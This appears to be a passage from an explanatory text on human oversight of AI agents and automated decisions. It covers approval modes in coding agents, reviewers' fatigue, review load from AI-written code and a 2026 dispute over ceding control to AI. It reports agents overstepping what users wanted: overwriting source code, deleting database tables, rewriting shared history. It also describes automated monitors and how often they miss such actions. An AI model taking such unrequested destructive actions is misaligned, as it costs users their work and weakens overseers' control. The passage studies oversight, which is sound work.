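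A court would have to adapt the test because nobody knows for certain what a detained defendant would have done if released. It could plant errors in the record, such as somebody else's conviction, and see whether judges spot them. To learn whether their other overrides help, it would need to show judges the score in some cases and not in others, as Dane County did. If a reviewer's main job is to hear people's side of the story, the agency should ask whether they got a real hearing, because a count of corrected errors can't measure that.

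The agency should treat the results mainly as evidence about its own design. If 18 of 20 officials miss the same planted error, disciplining them would only create another moral crumple zone. The agency should instead change the screen, the time allowed per file or the training, and then repeat the test.

If reviewers still introduce more errors than they correct, the agency should remove them from that check. It then has to decide whether to accept the software's 5% error rate without review. If it won't accept that rate, it should stop using the software for these decisions, because the reviewers were not reducing the error rate.

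## Software agents: approving each step or checking the result

An official who checks fraud labels judges one output per claim. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, may take a hundred actions on a single request, so its user has to choose which ones to check.

Say a developer asks an agent to fix a web shop that charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent searches the code for "delivery", opens three files, changes a line and runs the shop's tests. After each action, the agent's software feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next action. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries something else. When the tests pass, the agent may propose the change to the developer's colleagues or, if she has given it access, put it straight on the live site.

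She can divide the work with the agent in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the user does | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Answers yes or no before each one | In the loop |
| Approve only listed kinds | Answers for risky kinds, such as deleting files, and lets the rest run | In the loop for those kinds |
| Let it run and interrupt | Watches, and stops the agent if it goes wrong | On the loop |
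| Inspect the finished work | Reads the result before anyone uses it | Out of the loop for the steps, in the loop for the result |

A user who must approve every action has to stay at her desk. At ten seconds each, 100 approvals take 17 minutes, scattered over a task that might run for an hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a post about the company's coding agent, gives this as the main drawback of approving each action, because a user can't start a large task and walk away. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when necessary is less work, but the user needs a stop button she can reach in time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists an arrangement in which the user can read a log of the agent's activity but can't change its course, which leaves her out of the loop even if she reads every line.

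### What can be undone

Inspecting the finished work makes sense only if the user can still undo the mistakes she finds. Mistakes in code are unusually easy to undo because developers save their work in *commits*, small bundles of changes that they can reverse later. A bad edit in a project folder therefore wastes little more than the time it takes to notice it. Once someone has read a mistaken email, the sender can only apologise. A buyer can return shoes for the price of postage but can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable flight.

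A user's approval is most useful just before a step she can't reverse. Someone whose agent shops and writes emails might therefore let it search and draft freely, give it a spending limit for things she can return, and read every email before it goes out. She doesn't need to approve each of the 30 steps the agent takes to compare flights.

The type of action is only a rough guide, though. Restoring the shop's old code won't refund 10,000 customers whom the new code has charged twice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a division. The agent can read files and edit the project folder without a check, since developers can review those edits later, but most other actions require a check. Kai, an engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, lets the agent run for all his own coding but checks what it writes to other teams.

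A user also can't always tell from a request what she is approving. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a certain program. The program deployed the project but also overwrote its source code. In another test, a routine database update also deleted three tables. The paper's remedy was to run each command in an isolated copy first and show the approver a short list of its effects. The typical list was 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words, while the full record was about 10,000 words. The approver in these tests was an AI model, but a person has even more reason to prefer the short list.

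### From approving to interrupting

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

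This is a move from in the loop to on the loop, and it may well reflect growing trust. But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the change may only be people finding the setting they had wanted from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reposted by The Greek Courier, raises this possibility. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

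Independent data from real coding sessions suggest that interruption is a small part of supervision. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, but they objected to what it had done after about 46% of their prompts. Users mostly corrected the agent after it had finished a piece of work. Correcting work afterwards is fine for code in a folder, but it would be a bad way to supervise an agent that sends emails.

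### Why almost every request gets a yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could mean that they trust the agent, that they are tired of being asked, or that nearly all the requests are fine.

The approval rate doesn't show whether a user can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and two users each approve 97% of them all. One refuses the 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones she finds odd. The other refuses 30 at random and will usually catch none of the dangerous ones.

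The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything. Users can easily form an opinion about a plan because it is in plain language and concerns what they want. They probably reject many of these plans because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic got better evidence by planting an error, as an agency might do to test its benefits officials. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

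Fatigue seems to explain the decline, but not why five in six testers approved a dangerous command when they had hardly started. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so a developer with a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

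Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, a second AI model that approves or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had missed. The testers caught six that the check had missed, so using both would have stopped 943, only slightly more than the check alone.

This is the maker's own study of a feature it wants people to use, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. An earlier version of the check did less well on real cases, missing about nine (17%) of 52 in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's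 actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individuals and small teams. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. This is a form of routing. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make the same case for Cursor, a rival coding tool, arguing that people who see too many requests stop reading them. People would probably read requests more carefully if they were rare, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

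Without an automated check, many users would have had no check. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off.

A company that relies on staff to approve an agent's actions should check whether they actually review them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if the approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy states. It recommends looking at how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

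### Twice the code for each reviewer

When an agent runs without approval at each step, somebody has to check at the end what it produced. In software companies this usually happens at the *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company whose technology chief ordered engineers in June 2025 to double their pull requests. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 a month per engineer to 44, and about 90% of the changes were labeled as written by AI.

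Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

People reviewed more changes in total than before, but the number with no human reviewer grew roughly ninefold. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, 11 had no human reviewer. A year later, there were 310 changes for every 100 in the earlier period, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer.

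In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. Comments also fell on human-written changes, so lax review of AI-written code does not fully explain the drop.

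### What a reversion rate misses

Despite the thinner review at He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to revert more changes if people had stopped catching large numbers of obvious faults.

However, even at a constant revert rate, the number of reverts grows as developers make more changes. At a 2% rate, doubling the changes from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the reverts from 20 to 40. At this company, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, though changes rose faster.

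Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and a security hole may go unnoticed for a year. Code that works but that nobody understands won't cause a revert, but it will slow down whoever has to change it next. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and his colleagues checked for this and found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, though the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and how easy the code is to maintain.

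Breast screening has a better measure, the number of interval cancers, which doctors eventually find whether or not the radiologist suspected anything. A software company could get closer to such a measure by having an experienced developer carefully review a random sample of merged changes each month, including changes that no person had reviewed.

### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They compared over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The figures are the estimated gains from using every generation of AI coding tool, up to agents that work unattended:

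| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

They also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps became more common but total use of new apps did not grow.

Their explanation is a weak link. Each stage of making software combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are bad substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If the code *X* and the human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, a stage with that elasticity produces

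output = 1 / ∛(½/*X*³ + ½/*H*³)

If people do no more than before, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Raising output further would require people to do more or software to take over their part.

A shortage of reviewers could explain the pattern, but so could a shortage of good ideas or of time to test and launch things. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases doesn't show. So the study is good evidence that something after the coding stage limits output, but weaker evidence that review is the main cause.

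### Spending a fixed number of checks

If human attention is the scarce part, it should go where it does most good. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, propose a rule for one version of this problem. A company uses AI to estimate averages for several groups of cases, such as how satisfied customers are, and can afford a limited number of human checks to correct those estimates. The number of checks for each group should be proportional to

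√(*wA* / *c*)

where *w* is how much the group matters, *c* is the cost of a check, and *A* is the variance left in people's answers after making the best use of the AI's. *A* is small if the AI tracks people closely, or if people's answers hardly vary.

Suppose a shop's AI rates customer conversations about deliveries, refunds and complaints. The three groups matter equally, a check costs the same in each, and the manager can afford 160 checks. The AI is good at deliveries (*A* = 1), fair at refunds (*A* = 4) and bad at complaints (*A* = 25). A group's expected squared error is *A* divided by its number of checks. The manager divides the checks in proportion to the square roots of *A*, which are 1, 2 and 5, so deliveries get 20 checks, refunds 40 and complaints 100.

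| Way of dividing 160 checks | Deliveries | Refunds | Complaints | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 53 | 53 | 53 | 0.56 |
| In proportion to *A* | 5 | 21 | 133 | 0.56 |
| In proportion to √*A* | 20 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |

If the manager divided the checks equally among the groups, it would take 225 of them to get the error down to 0.40. Using nearly all of them on the complaints is no better, because each extra check in a group reduces the error less than the one before.

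The manager doesn't know *A* in advance, so the method estimates it along the way. Each human answer improves the estimate for its group and shows how far off the AI was. The method then assigns the next check to the group where it could plausibly help most for its cost, with some allowance for groups the manager still knows little about.

In simulations, this matched the accuracy of equal shares with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The gain is large only when the groups differ a lot, so a company whose AI is about equally reliable everywhere might as well divide its checks equally.

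The rule is for estimating averages, so it won't help a reviewer find the one email an agent should never have sent. To catch mistakes like that, she should start with the actions where a mistake is likely, would do serious harm and is one she could spot, and weigh those factors against the time each check takes. She should also check a few other actions at random, in case a supposedly safe kind has become unsafe.

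### The November 2026 dispute

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report by Mills (2026) published on 25 November, described an argument over how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. According to her sources, some Anthropic employees believe that people will, and in many cases should, give authority to AI systems far more intelligent than humans. Mills also reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

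People who favour handing over control point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the software crashes less often than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Critics reply that people could give up control altogether through a series of such reasonable steps. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

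Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he opposes letting AI govern society, even if it would be more efficient. He has mixed views on letting AI complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. This could save lives, but it may need limits where it destroys jobs too fast or where AI builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times observed in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

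He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sided with him. The charge has some force, because these companies all sell agents that do more and more by themselves. The public positions are also closer than the quarrel suggests, since Altman and Amodei have both called handing society over to AI a "terrible idea".

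Amodei's distinction is useful. A car has a passenger who picks the destination, and most people agree on what counts as a crash. But there is no agreed measure of how well a country is governed, so we can't use statistics to settle who should govern it.

But a large number of completed tasks can add up to something more like governing. Software that refuses one loan completes a task. If most lenders follow the same score, its designers have a good deal of power over who can start a business, though nobody voted on it. Anthropic has a similar problem with its own code. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of it in September and speeds up work on the next model. A developer could approve or reverse each change to the code, but how large a part AI should play in building its successors is one of the decisions Amodei wants people to keep.
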